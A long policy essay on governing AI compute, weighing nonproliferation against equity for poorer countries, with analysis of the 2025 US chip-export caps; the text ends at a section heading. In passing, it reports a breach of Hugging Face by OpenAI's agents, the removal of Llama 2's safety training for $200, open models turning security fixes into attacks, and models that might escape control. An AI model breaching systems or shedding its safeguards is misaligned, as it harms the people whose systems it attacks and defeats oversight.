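# AI Safety Researchers on Compute Access and Nonproliferation

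## The 2024 case for governing compute, and the conflict it identified

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Most of it comes from specialised chips in large data centres, and very few companies can make those chips. Governments already treat them as a strategic good. In October 2022, the United States barred sales to China of the chips most relevant to AI. Some researchers who worry about catastrophic risks from AI also want to use this scarcity for nonproliferation, which means keeping a dangerous capability, or the means of making it, from spreading to more states or groups. They worry most about frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Such a model might help a terrorist group design a pathogen, or might escape its developers' control.

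Many of the same researchers want poorer countries to share in AI's benefits. This aim can conflict with nonproliferation, because the chips that would let a country build its own models for medicine or farming would also let someone there build or run a dangerous one. How much the two aims conflict depends on the kind of access a country gets.

### What compute does, and four forms of access

A model is a very large set of numbers called parameters or weights. In training, chips process enormous amounts of data and adjust the weights until the model predicts that data well. In use, or inference, chips apply the finished weights to each new request. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) reported that the compute used in notable training runs had doubled about every six months and had grown by a factor of 350 million in 13 years. One training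 run takes far more compute than one answer, but users ask for so many answers that inference consumes most of the total. Amazon's cloud division said inference made up 90 per cent of its workload. A single running copy may need only a few dozen chips. Compute therefore limits both what models an actor can build and how many copies it can run.

| Form of access | Can the supplier monitor use? | Can the supplier withdraw it? |
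|---|---|---|
| Owning chips in one's own data centre | No, once the chips have left the supplier's hands | Not easily |
| Renting compute through a cloud service | In part: who computes, and how much | Yes, at any time |
| Model access through an app or a programming interface (API) | Yes, request by request | Yes, and it can refuse single requests |
| Open weights that anyone can download | No | Never |

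The ability to control or monitor a chip's use depends mostly on who holds the chip. The holder controls its power supply and network connection, and can shut everyone else out. A company that has sold a chip has no practical control over it, and Sastry and colleagues called proposals to build controls into the hardware highly speculative. A cloud company keeps its chips and bills by the chip-hour, so it knows how much each customer computes. It can often tell training from inference, because a cluster that serves the public needs constant internet traffic, but it cannot easily see what a customer's model is for.

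Publishing a model's weights permanently ends the developer's power to monitor users, ban them or recall the model, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) explained in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). Training a model to refuse harmful requests still has an effect after publication, but it is easy to remove. Sastry and colleagues cited a team that stripped the safety features from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one chip and $200.

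### Why compute and not data or algorithms

Five of the 2024 paper's nineteen authors listed OpenAI as an affiliation: Girish Sastry, Miles Brundage, Cullen O'Keefe, Richard Ngo and Sarah Shoker. Sastry was a corresponding author, along with Lennart Heim of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and Haydn Belfield of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Others, including the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, worked at Oxford, Toronto, Georgetown, Harvard and Montreal. The paper states that authorship implies neither agreement with every claim nor an employer's endorsement, so it is not a statement of OpenAI policy. The affiliations still matter because controls on compute can protect leading developers from competition. The paper lists regulatory capture among the dangers of its proposals.

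The 2024 case for governing compute rests on four properties. Large clusters are detectable, since 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. Compute is excludable, because two users cannot use the same computing time and the holder can deny access to either. It is quantifiable, because anyone with access can count chips and look up their specifications. And the supply chain is concentrated. Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre AI chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced ones, and TSMC relied on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. Algorithms are harder to control because once someone posts one online, others can copy it with almost no effort or expense. The US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Data is hard to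 control for much the same reason.

The case for governing compute applies to large general-purpose models and is weaker for others. Training AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes, took about a hundredth of the compute used to train GPT-4. If a specialised model of that size could help someone make a biological weapon, limits on big clusters would not prevent its training.

One way governments can use compute is allocation, which means influencing who develops AI and for what. Sastry and colleagues distinguished two kinds of allocation between countries. Negative redistribution makes compute harder for chosen countries to obtain, because they are rivals or fail to regulate AI. Positive redistribution ensures that chosen countries obtain it, to promote global equity or development. They doubted that setting aside chips for poorer countries would do much good yet, since a large data centre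 also needs electricity, water and specialists. They suggested long-term help with building such capacity, data centres shared by several states, and, as the quickest measure, reserving some existing compute for these countries at a subsidised price, which amounts to renting and so leaves control with the provider.

### Why wider spread might raise the risk

The argument for negative redistribution on grounds of safety, rather than rivalry, has four steps. Sastry and colleagues presented them in different places but did not combine them into one argument. Evidence partly supports the claims about misuse and oversight, while those about racing and coordination rest almost entirely on reasoning.

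If frontier compute spreads from five countries to fifty, more people will be in a position to misuse it, including officials, employees, customers and thieves. There is good evidence that capable models can do harm if misused. AISI ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, through a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, the model got as far as Opus 4.5, a leading closed model from seven months earlier, although the simulation had no active defenders. *Open-weight models*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, lists an October 2026 experiment in which the successor, GLM-5.3, turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at about $1,000 per release. These results don't measure how misuse grows with the number of countries that hold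 large clusters. Another public cluster in a country with no record of attacks adds some risk, but nobody has estimated how much.

Oversight would also differ from place to place, and it is already uneven within the United States. The Next Web reported in *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that a voluntary White House framework reviews certain closed models for cyber risk and apparently leaves out open ones. Smugglers have moved chips past US export controls. Reckless frontier AI developers would plausibly seek out the states with the weakest rules, but this is an inference from other industries.

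The argument about racing is that a government that can see its rivals' clusters but not their purpose will assume the worst and build faster, with less care. Sastry and colleagues compared this to the Cold War "missile gap," when mistaken estimates of Soviet missiles created political pressure on the United States to build more of its own. That case involved secrecy between two superpowers, so it offers little evidence about whether a dozen mid-sized countries with modest clusters would speed up the leaders, who are already racing one another.

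The paper warns in a single sentence, in footnote 87, that states may find it harder to agree on responsible uses of compute if many of them hold it. Each additional party to a negotiation can refuse or defect. But footnote 91 suggests that wider access in the Global South would make AI development more visible and so help international coordination. Both could be true at different stages, since a state with no compute has little to offer in a treaty and little reason to sign one, while a state with a lot of compute can make it fail.

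### The conflict in footnote 88

Sastry and colleagues identify the conflict with equity immediately after footnote 87. They consider it reasonable that, other things equal, policymakers may want AI compute to stay in countries with strong state capacity, to prevent misuse or diversion. State capacity is a government's ability to make and enforce rules, here including rules on who uses chips and for what. Research in political economy finds that it correlates strongly with economic development. A policy that keeps compute away from states with low capacity will therefore disproportionately deny it to poorer states and deepen existing inequality.

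The argument does not depend on prejudice against poor countries. If, hypothetically, nine in ten rich countries could police their data centres properly but only three in ten poor countries could, a licensing office that tested only for this ability would reject one in ten rich countries and seven in ten poor ones. The paper added that some states in the Global South have the capacity to regulate compute, so testing each state individually would treat them fairly, while a rule based on income or region would not.

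They respond to this conflict by supporting efforts to build state capacity in the Global South, so that policymakers face less of a trade-off. This is hard to fault as a long-run aim, but competent regulators and courts take many years to build, and the poorer country goes without compute in the meantime. They offered no programme or budget, and said detailed recommendations on such programmes were beyond their capacities.

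The premise about safety is also questionable, because strong state capacity helps a government stop smugglers and criminals but doesn't restrain the government itself. Sastry and colleagues counted oppressive surveillance among the extreme risks of AI, so a capable autocracy could meet a standard for enforcement and still fail any sensible test for misuse.

The conflict also depends on the form of access. When a ministry in a poor country rents compute in a well-policed data centre abroad, the provider does the monitoring, so the ministry's own state capacity matters much less. Footnote 88 therefore applies most to owning chips. But renting makes the country dependent on a foreign supplier that can raise prices or cut off service for political reasons, a vulnerability the paper describes. Renting and model access thus ease the safety problem by leaving the poorer country with less control,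 which is a difficulty for the equity case for wider access.

### How long scarcity can contain a capability

Withholding chips disadvantages poorer countries for as long as it continues, but the safety gain may not last as long, because the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) modelled this decline (Pilz and Heim had also worked on the 2024 paper). They defined compute efficiency as the relation between spending on training compute and the resulting model's performance. It rises when a dollar buys more operations or when better algorithms need fewer operations. Following Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), who had analysed data similarly in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, they distinguished two effects. The access effect lets more actors afford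 a given level of performance, and the performance effect lets each actor get a better model for the same budget.

An invented example shows both. Suppose the cost of a capability starts at $100 million and halves every year. After three years it is $12.5 million, within reach of a mid-sized company or a small state. The leader who still spends $100 million now gets eight times as much effective compute. The resulting model will be more capable than the $12.5 million one, though not eight times as capable, since each doubling of compute tends to bring a smaller improvement.

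The real decline has been faster where researchers have measured it. Pilz and colleagues cited a doubling of chip performance per dollar about every two years, and a halving every nine months of the compute that image-recognition algorithms need. Together, these cut costs by a factor of about 3.6 a year. That closely matches the price of training one standard image classifier, which fell from $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. At that rate, the $100 million capability would cost about $2.2 million after three years.

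The two effects mean that limits on compute can keep a country or company away from the frontier for as long as leaders keep gaining from scale, but cannot keep a given level of capability scarce for long. Pilz and colleagues used the term "critical period" for the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious actors. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, a summary for GovAI, Heim and Pilz accepted that governments may sometimes do well to "buy time" by limiting irresponsible actors' access to compute, but they expected capabilities to spread even if leaders shared nothing.

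For simplicity, the model assumes that each actor's spending stays constant, that all actors benefit equally from better efficiency, and that each can use only the models it has trained itself. Leaders have raised their spending faster than others, which widens their lead. The third assumption fails when weights are open, because a group with no training budget can download what a richer group has trained. The relevant delay is then the time until some well-funded developer decides to release the weights.

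That delay is now a matter of months, much less than the time it takes to build a regulator. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months on its general capability index. On cyber tasks, AISI measured a gap of 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025, and Epoch AI put it at 6 to 7 months in October. Public benchmarks may understate the gap. The LessWrong analysis *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 on private ones.

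Chinese companies train many of the leading open models, despite US limits on the chips they can buy. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and AISI found it the most cyber-capable open-weight model at the time of its tests. Moonshot launched the open-weight model Kimi K3 the next month. However, Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found that Anthropic had spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two Chinese rivals, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. It roughly estimates that training on a stronger model's outputs might make up for a several-fold shortage of compute, but probably not a tenfold one. The performance effect therefore seems to hold: limits on chips help keep these companies behind, but don't prevent anyone from getting models as capable as last year's best.

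People who have a model's weights may also lack the hardware to run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, Tunguz noted, and even in a compressed format of half a byte each they would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, more than any laptop can hold. Smaller models need less hardware, and they are improving quickly. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models which fit on consumer graphics chips matched the best models of a year earlier or less. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, compared thousands of open models and found that the size needed for a given benchmark score had shrunk about tenfold in a year. He also simulated frauds and disinformation campaigns, and nearly all of them could run on consumer hardware. Lowering the legal thresholds to catch such uses would also cover ordinary research and business, which often need more compute than the frauds do. However, shrinking a model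 can make it less capable. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek transferred the skills of its R1 model into smaller ones, the score on a test of graduate-level science fell from 71.5 per cent to 49.1 in a version with 7 billion parameters, and to 33.8 in one with 1.5 billion.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, distinguished policies aimed at the frontier, where huge clusters remain necessary, from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as helping a novice to hack a power grid. She argued that containing a fixed capability indefinitely would require inspectors to watch ever smaller machines, as if bomb-makers needed less uranium each year until the traces in ordinary soil were enough. She proposed instead to treat the lag as an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which society knows what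 is coming and can prepare. Utilities could rework their security, laboratories could screen orders for synthetic DNA, and governments could stockpile protective equipment. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), which Heim co-authored, had made a related case that restriction becomes less feasible as developers multiply and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones.

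Toner favoured keeping new frontier models closed for a time, because each extra month lengthens the buffer, and she thought export controls were a realistic way to limit who can build the largest clusters. She conceded that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very fast, and that her argument does not cover systems that escape human control. Biology poses a further difficulty. Pilz and colleagues warned that even a superior model may not find a cure for an agent that a weaker one helped to design, so the case for holding a capability back as long as possible is strongest there.

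The value of a delay also depends on who can use it. AISI described the lag as preparation time for defenders with access to the most capable closed systems. A hospital network in a low-income country may have neither that access nor the staff to act on a warning. Weak state capacity, which counts against letting its government own chips, also slows its defences. Open models can help such defenders. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used the open model GLM-5.2 to defend itself during a breach by OpenAI's agents, although The Next Web quoted a critic who replied that hospitals cannot change tactics in a week as ransomware crews can. Governments that withhold chips to gain time would have to use that time to give poorer countries model access and money for defence. Otherwise the countries denied chips will also be the least protected when the capability reaches everyone.

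## GovAI's 2025 report and the equity case for wider access

The 2024 paper suggested subsidised compute for poorer countries but did not work out a programme. In early 2025, the GovAI report *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) examined what richer countries could share, and on what terms. It defined benefit sharing as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic and wider social benefits. Heim's seven co-authors included the legal scholar Jake Okechukwu Effoduh, Katya Klinova of the United Nations, and Chinasa Okolo of the Brookings Institution, who studies AI in developing countries. Like the 2024 paper, the report represents its authors' views and not necessarily their employers'.

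### The equity case

Nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty, and about 590 million still will in 2030 if progress continues at its current rate. AI could help by raising productivity and improving health care, teaching and farming. The strongest part of the growth argument concerns the harm to countries without access to AI. Many low- and middle-income countries compete in the world economy by doing labour-intensive work cheaply. If AI elsewhere does that work for less, a country with poor access could end up worse off than before. Dennis and colleagues treated this as a possibility, and acknowledged that some economists expect AI to have only a modest effect on growth.

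Their second argument is about technological self-determination, a country's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its people's needs, without undue outside control. A government whose hospitals and tax offices run on foreign AI has to worry about what the supplier's government wants, as oil importers do. It may also struggle to regulate models that foreign companies train abroad and deploy inside its borders.

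Developers also optimise most leading models for English speakers, and performance suffers in other languages. With some compute of their own, local developers could work on regional diseases, local crops, or tools that still work when the internet goes down. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) adds that poor infrastructure makes it harder to collect and process local data. This equity argument is the easiest to reconcile with nonproliferation, because adapting an existing model to a new language takes far less compute than training a frontier model.

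### Where the compute is

Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024), in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, counted the cloud regions of six large American and Chinese cloud companies in October 2023. A cloud region is a cluster of linked data centres that customers can choose to compute in. Seventeen countries and territories had regions with Nvidia's A100 or H100 chips, the types most useful for training, and the researchers called these places the Compute North. Another 13, the Compute South, had only an older chip better suited to running finished models. Everywhere else was Compute Desert, where none of the six companies offered AI chips. The Desert included all low-income countries and some rich ones.

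ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reported on a follow-up by Oxford researchers that added three European companies and found AI chips in 33 countries, 24 of which could support training. Brazil was the only one in South America, and South Africa was the only one in Africa. The first census had also found older chips in Argentina, Chile and Peru, so the two counts may not use the same cut-off. S&P Global (2026) noted that Oracle plans one cloud region in Kenya and two in Morocco, which would be Africa's first public cloud regions outside South Africa.

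By this measure, compute is spreading. The United States and China had 49 of the 101 regions with AI chips in 2023 and 48 of 132 in the follow-up. But the method records which chips a region offers, not how many, so a small site counts as much as a huge one. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs and production data to estimate volumes. It estimates that since 2022, 72 per cent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, leaving less than a fifth for all other countries.

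Experts told Lehdonvirta and colleagues that developers can usually send training jobs to American regions without losing much performance. A start-up in Nairobi can rent chips in Virginia if it can afford them. The location of chips therefore matters less for growth than for self-determination, because a government can most easily enforce its rules on machines in its own territory. Unlike a Compute Desert government, a Compute North government could demand an audit before a company trains a model in its country.

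Even a local data centre may not give a government that control. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects, which accounted for 48 per cent of the total investment value. The estimate is rough because the team could not identify any operator for 36 per cent of the value. US law can compel American companies to hand over data wherever they store it.

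### Three things to share

Dennis and colleagues grouped the options by what changes hands.

| What is shared | What the recipient gains | What risk it adds | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources, such as compute, skills and data | The means to build or adapt its own models | More groups can train dangerous models or compete at the frontier | The provider, if the compute is rented. Chips, skills and published data are hard to take back |
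| Access to finished models | Immediate use, without the cost of development | Misuse, which the developer can limit through an API but not with open weights | The developer or its government, except with open weights |
| Money | A free choice of what to buy, including things unrelated to AI | Little directly, though money can buy compute | The donor can stop future payments |

Compute is the hardest case because leading states compete to accumulate chips. Dennis and colleagues thought that buying chips for other governments would often run against the leading states' incentives. They considered two alternatives more feasible. The first is a shared compute pool, which several states would fund jointly, as European states fund the particle physics laboratory CERN. The pool would grant computing time to applicants by agreed criteria, such as where they work and whether their project would benefit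 poorer countries. The Tony Blair Institute's *State of Compute Access* (2023) had proposed similar regional arrangements, along with a development fund that would hold a reserve of AI chips as collateral for later investment.

The other is a cloud subsidy, in which a government, charity or cloud company pays part of a developer's bill and can raise, lower or end the support as needed. The subsidy can cover direct use of virtual machines, for teams with the expertise to design their own models, or ready-made tools, for teams that only want to build an application. The cloud company could also classify its customers' workloads to check that nobody is using the subsidy to train a high-risk model.

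Under either arrangement the chips can stay in a well-policed data centre, which eases the state-capacity problem from the 2024 paper. The main difference is who decides whether access continues: a sponsor can end a subsidy when it loses interest, but no single donor can easily cut off a recipient if recipients have votes in a pool. Neither arrangement exists on a large scale for poor countries. The United States, Britain and the European Union have built public compute programmes mainly for their own researchers. A US partnership for developing countries pledged $100 million for training and wider access to AI, about half of what Google spent on compute to train one model, Gemini Ultra.

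Compute also has limited value without people who know how to use it, and those people tend to emigrate. In 2022, only a fifth of the AI researchers who had trained in India reportedly stayed there.

Giving money avoids most of these problems, and a poor country might reasonably prefer clean water to chips, but it is hard to get anyone to pay. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. OpenAI started with a similar arrangement, which capped investors' returns and gave the excess to its non-profit, but by early 2025 it was reportedly planning to drop the cap. Governments have a poor record too. In 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN target of giving 0.7 per cent of national income in foreign aid. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes taxing the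 use of AI, so that countries without chips would also collect revenue. A country that could tax use within its own borders would not have to rely on donors, though its users might pay more.

Dennis and colleagues recommended starting with digital infrastructure and narrow applications. Most other kinds of sharing depend on cables, phone masts and affordable devices, which are useful even if AI disappoints. A narrow application, such as a tool for spotting crop disease, can improve a public service while offering less to an attacker than a general-purpose model would. Rich countries also have a selfish reason to pay, because their companies gain customers.

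This is a sensible first step, but it mostly avoids the conflict between equity and nonproliferation. A country with fast internet and a good crop-disease app still depends on others for its most capable models. Some narrow systems are also unsafe, most obviously specialised biological models.

### Whether markets will do it anyway

Governments might do better to spend their money on something else if AI is spreading on its own, and there is a fair amount of evidence that it is. People in over 150 countries have downloaded open models such as Llama 2, and in January 2025 the main chatbots were available in most of the world. Prices per token, the small pieces of text developers use for billing, were falling quickly.

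But a price that is trivial in one country can be prohibitive in another. Dennis and colleagues calculated that one million tokens of input and one million of output cost about $18 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That was roughly 9 per cent of monthly GDP per head in India and 17 per cent in Ethiopia. By a conversion they give elsewhere, a million tokens is about eight or nine books of text.

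These figures are from early 2025, but the example is easy to update. The percentages imply a monthly GDP per head of about $200 in India and $106 in Ethiopia. At $6 for the same tokens, a model would cost 3 per cent of that income in India and just under 6 per cent in Ethiopia. But people now also use AI agents, which can use many more tokens than a person asking questions. Someone who used ten times as many tokens at the same price would pay $60, or 30 per cent of monthly GDP per head in India and 57 per cent in Ethiopia. Falling prices close the gap only if they fall faster than the number of tokens needed for useful work grows.

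Subscriptions have the same problem. In January 2025 ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month everywhere, which was at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. Companies such as Netflix already charge less in poorer markets, but AI developers that are losing money may not want to. Customers elsewhere could also use a virtual private network to get the lower price.

Actual use is very uneven. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (2025), which draws on Microsoft's usage data, estimated that 15 per cent of working-age people worldwide used AI. The figure was 59 per cent in both Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, and rates were lower in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. Microsoft has little data on Russia, Iran and parts of China, but that would hardly explain the gap between Singapore and sub-Saharan Africa.

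Part of the explanation is that about a third of the world's people have no reliable internet access. Only 27 per cent of people in low-income countries are online, according to *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*. Access also varies widely within countries. One study of sub-Saharan Africa found that 47 per cent of city dwellers had internet access, compared with 12 per cent of rural residents. Free models and cloud credits would therefore go first to people who are already relatively well off, which supports the recommendation to begin with infrastructure.

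Markets seem likely to bring cheap chatbots to most people who are online, but they may not give countries control over the technology. Some countries may be right not to pursue that control. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, argues that for countries behind the frontier, adopting AI quickly can matter more than AI sovereignty. Spending on rural broadband, for example, would often do more for growth than spending on a national supercomputer.

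A more troubling objection is that wider access could hurt the people it is meant to help. An engineered disease or a cyberattack can cross borders, and poorer countries have fewer resources to respond. Dennis and colleagues accepted that harms from misuse and from riskier competition could outweigh the benefits, though nobody has shown that they would. If the objection is right, limits on the most dangerous capabilities are partly in poor countries' interest, and their governments have a reason to accept some conditions.

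### What the conditions cost

Benefit sharing can also be part of a trade, in which a government adopts safety rules or helps keep chips from third parties in return for compute or model access. A precedent is Atoms for Peace, the US programme of the 1950s that promoted civilian uses of nuclear technology while trying to contain military ones.

Such a bargain could calm a race, because a country that expects a share of the gains has less reason to run a risky programme of its own. But in some models of AI competition, sharing technology may bring a lagging state close enough to the leader that it decides to compete. Sharing money or narrow applications seems less likely to have that effect than sharing compute.

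The first danger for the recipient is dependence. If a country builds its clinics' records and its tax system around a foreign model and the supplier then withdraws it, the country may be worse off than if it had never been offered the model, because it has passed up the chance to develop an alternative. Dennis and colleagues described how a leading state could exploit this by threatening to cut off access unless the recipient changes an unrelated policy. A state could also restrict a technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then offer to relax the restriction in exchange for concessions.

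Companies now sell "sovereign AI" products to governments with these worries, but the products may not help much. According to CIO Dive, a Stanford review of products from Microsoft, Google, Amazon's cloud division, Nvidia and OpenAI found that they meet some demands for local control but deepen customers' reliance on the sellers. The Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* favours limited independence, in which countries pool enough compute to have a fallback. They would not match the leaders, but they would have less to fear from a threat to cut off service.

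Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, doubt that the leading powers will share AI's benefits on fair terms. They point out that poorer countries have provided genetic resources for medical research and usually not received the resulting products in return. They suggest looking for bargaining power. India, for example, could demand better terms because it is OpenAI's second-largest market. Smaller and poorer countries have much less to bargain with, unless they negotiate together.

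The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a long-lasting but unequal bargain. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states. The other members gave up the right to acquire nuclear weapons in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament negotiations, with no deadline. Dennis and colleagues credited the treaty with important safety restrictions, but noted that the inequality it created has become more contentious over time.

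A similar bargain over compute could harm the weaker side more. A country can run its factories and hospitals without nuclear weapons, but the chips that train a dangerous model also have ordinary economic uses. On the other hand, a compute agreement could be easier to relax. If the agreement required governments to review the threshold, they could raise it as training gets cheaper and defences improve, freeing older capabilities from control.

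The outcome would depend on who wrote the rules. Dennis and colleagues cited a UN finding that 118 countries had joined none of seven major international AI governance initiatives outside the UN, and only the G7 countries had joined all seven. They wanted poorer countries to help write the rules on safety as well as those on sharing. In those negotiations, these countries could press for an expiry date on the restrictions, or for a published standard that any state could meet to have them lifted.

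## The US rule that limited AI chips by country

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the US government issued a rule that set conditions of this kind for most of the world. It limited how many AI chips each country could import and allowed more for buyers who met American security standards. The government wrote the terms itself and invited comments afterwards. The Trump administration withdrew the rule four months later, before companies had to comply, so nobody observed its effects. Its text and some arithmetic still show whom it would have restricted.

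### Three groups of countries

The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued by the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions. Companies in eighteen allied and partner countries, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, could keep buying chips if they certified that they would not pass them on. Countries under a US arms embargo, including China, remained almost entirely shut out, as did Macau. All other countries fell into a middle group whose chip imports were capped. This group included India, Brazil and Kenya, as well as rich countries such as Switzerland and Singapore.

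The bureau chose the eighteen countries by two tests. The government had to have measures against the diversion of advanced technology, and local firms had to be likely to use AI in ways that served the security interests of the United States and its allies. The first test measures something like the state capacity that Sastry and colleagues meant in 2024, and the second is about political alignment. The rule gave no threshold for either, so a government in the middle group could not tell how far short it fell. None of the eighteen is in Africa, Latin America or South Asia.

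### The cap and the ways around it

The bureau counted chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Gadget Review's *AI Chip Security Gap* put the limit for small orders at about 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth some $40 million. The other limits convert to H100s at the same rate.

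| Route for a middle-group country | Limit in TPP | Approximate number of H100s | Counts towards the country's cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, no licence needed | 26.9 million per owner per year | 1,700 | No |
| Ordinary licences | 790 million per country for 2025 to 2027 | 50,000 | Yes |
| Ordinary licences, after security assurances from the government | Up to 1,580 million per country | Up to 100,000 | Yes |
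| National approved operator | 633 million per company per country in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 | No |
| Universal approved operator | No fixed number, but at most 7 per cent of the company's chips in any one such country | Depends on the company's size | No |

The Bureau of Industry and Security would normally have approved licences until a country reached its cap, and refused them after that. Under the small-order exemption, set out in the bureau's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025), the limit applied to the ultimate parent company, so a firm could not multiply its allowance by creating subsidiaries. The buyer had to certify that it had not already received its full allowance for the year, and the exemption did not cover sales through distributors.

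Approved operators could install far more chips in a country than its cap allowed. Companies based in the United States or the eighteen partner countries could apply for universal status, which let them build data centres almost anywhere under one authorisation. They had to keep at least 75 per cent of their controlled chips in the United States and the partner countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), and American companies had to keep at least half in the United States. A company with the equivalent of a million H100s could therefore have put 70,000 of them in Kenya, which is more than Kenya's cap, and none would have counted towards it.

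Companies from the middle group could apply for national status, one country at a time. The Bureau of Industry and Security set their limits about a year behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. According to the bureau's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, applicants had to meet FedRAMP High, a demanding US government standard for cloud security, and rules on staff, ownership and supply chains. A large American cloud company already has the staff for this, while a new operator in Lagos or Dhaka would have had to build up most of it first. The rule left poorer countries generous access to compute, but the easiest way to get it was through foreign owners.

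### What a capped country could train

In 16-bit arithmetic, which developers commonly use for training, 790 million TPP is about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations per second at full speed. Real training runs reach perhaps 40 per cent of that, or 2 × 10¹⁹. At that rate, a country that put its entire allowance into one cluster could carry out 10²⁶ operations in about two months. In practice, several owners would have shared the chips, and most would have used them to run models rather than train them.

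The rule also restricted the export of model weights, but only for closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Companies from the United States and the eighteen partners could store these weights in most countries if they met security conditions. The bureau would normally have refused a licence for other companies outside the partner countries. The rule also applied to weights that foreign developers had trained on chips made with American technology.

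Open weights were exempt, as was any closed model less capable than the best open one. The bureau judged that the benefits of open models to small research groups and businesses outweighed the risks for the time being. Epoch AI estimated that by 2026 open models were only about four months behind closed ones, so each closed model would soon have become exempt, shrinking the control considerably. The rule set no new limits on access through an app or API.

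The cap would also have weakened over time as algorithms improved. Pilz and colleagues reported that the computing power needed for a given result halves every nine months, and at that rate the same chips could do sixteen times as much after three years. Faster chips would not have weakened the cap, because the bureau set it in operations per second, so a country would have reached it with fewer chips.

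Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had made a similar point about China in his 2024 report *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*. He projected that by 2027, buyers limited to older chips could pay roughly ten times as much to train models, which would price them out of the frontier. But they would reach any given capability only two or three years after the leaders, as long as algorithmic advances remained public. The bureau seems to have accepted this. It described its aim as staged diffusion, which would give the government time to understand each generation of models before the weights and the largest clusters spread.

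### Whom the cap would have restricted

In The Diplomat's *Framework for AI Diffusion*, Fatih Oktay objected that the rule would divide the world into AI "haves" and "have nots" based on whether countries would side with the United States against China. The bureau argued that the middle group could still develop any model short of the frontier, and cited the UN's development goals in support. The numbers support the bureau's position for most poor countries and Oktay's for a few large ones.

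The Oxford researchers' follow-up census found AI chips in South Africa but none in Kenya. In 2025, Cassava Technologies, an African company, announced that it would install about 3,000 Nvidia chips in South Africa, and a total of about 12,000 in five African countries over the next three to four years. The first batch equals 6 per cent of South Africa's cap, and the whole programme equals about 5 per cent of the five countries' combined caps.

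Money and electricity limited Kenya and South Africa much more than the rule did. Filling the cap would have cost a country about $1.2 billion for chips alone, at the price implied by the small-order figure. By Sastry and colleagues' estimate, those chips would have drawn more than 60 megawatts before cooling. The small-order exemption also allowed each owner $40 million of chips a year, with no limit on the number of owners. Ten separate buyers in Kenya could have imported 17,000 chips a year without any of them counting toward the national cap.

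India, by contrast, would probably have reached its cap well before the end of 2027 unless its operators won approval. In May 2025 its government said that its public AI programme had about 34,000 chips available. Some were less powerful than an H100, and any that arrived before 2025 would not have counted toward the cap, but private companies were also building large clusters. The cap was also the same regardless of population, so it allowed India about 35 chips per million people and a country of five million people 10,000 per million.

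The rule set its strictest limits on countries on the arms-embargo list, which tend to be overlooked in the debate about the middle group. They include some of the world's poorest states, such as Haiti, Somalia and South Sudan. Buyers there could not use even the small-order exemption. Few of them could have afforded a cluster, but the list predates modern AI, and a country's place on it does not depend on how secure its universities are or what they want to compute.

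These comparisons cover only one point in time. The bureau set no allocations after 2027, so an investor planning a ten-year data centre in a middle-group country could not know how many chips it could install. That uncertainty might have discouraged investment even in countries far below the cap, though no one had time to measure the effect.

### Partners, Chinese suppliers and Anthropic's support

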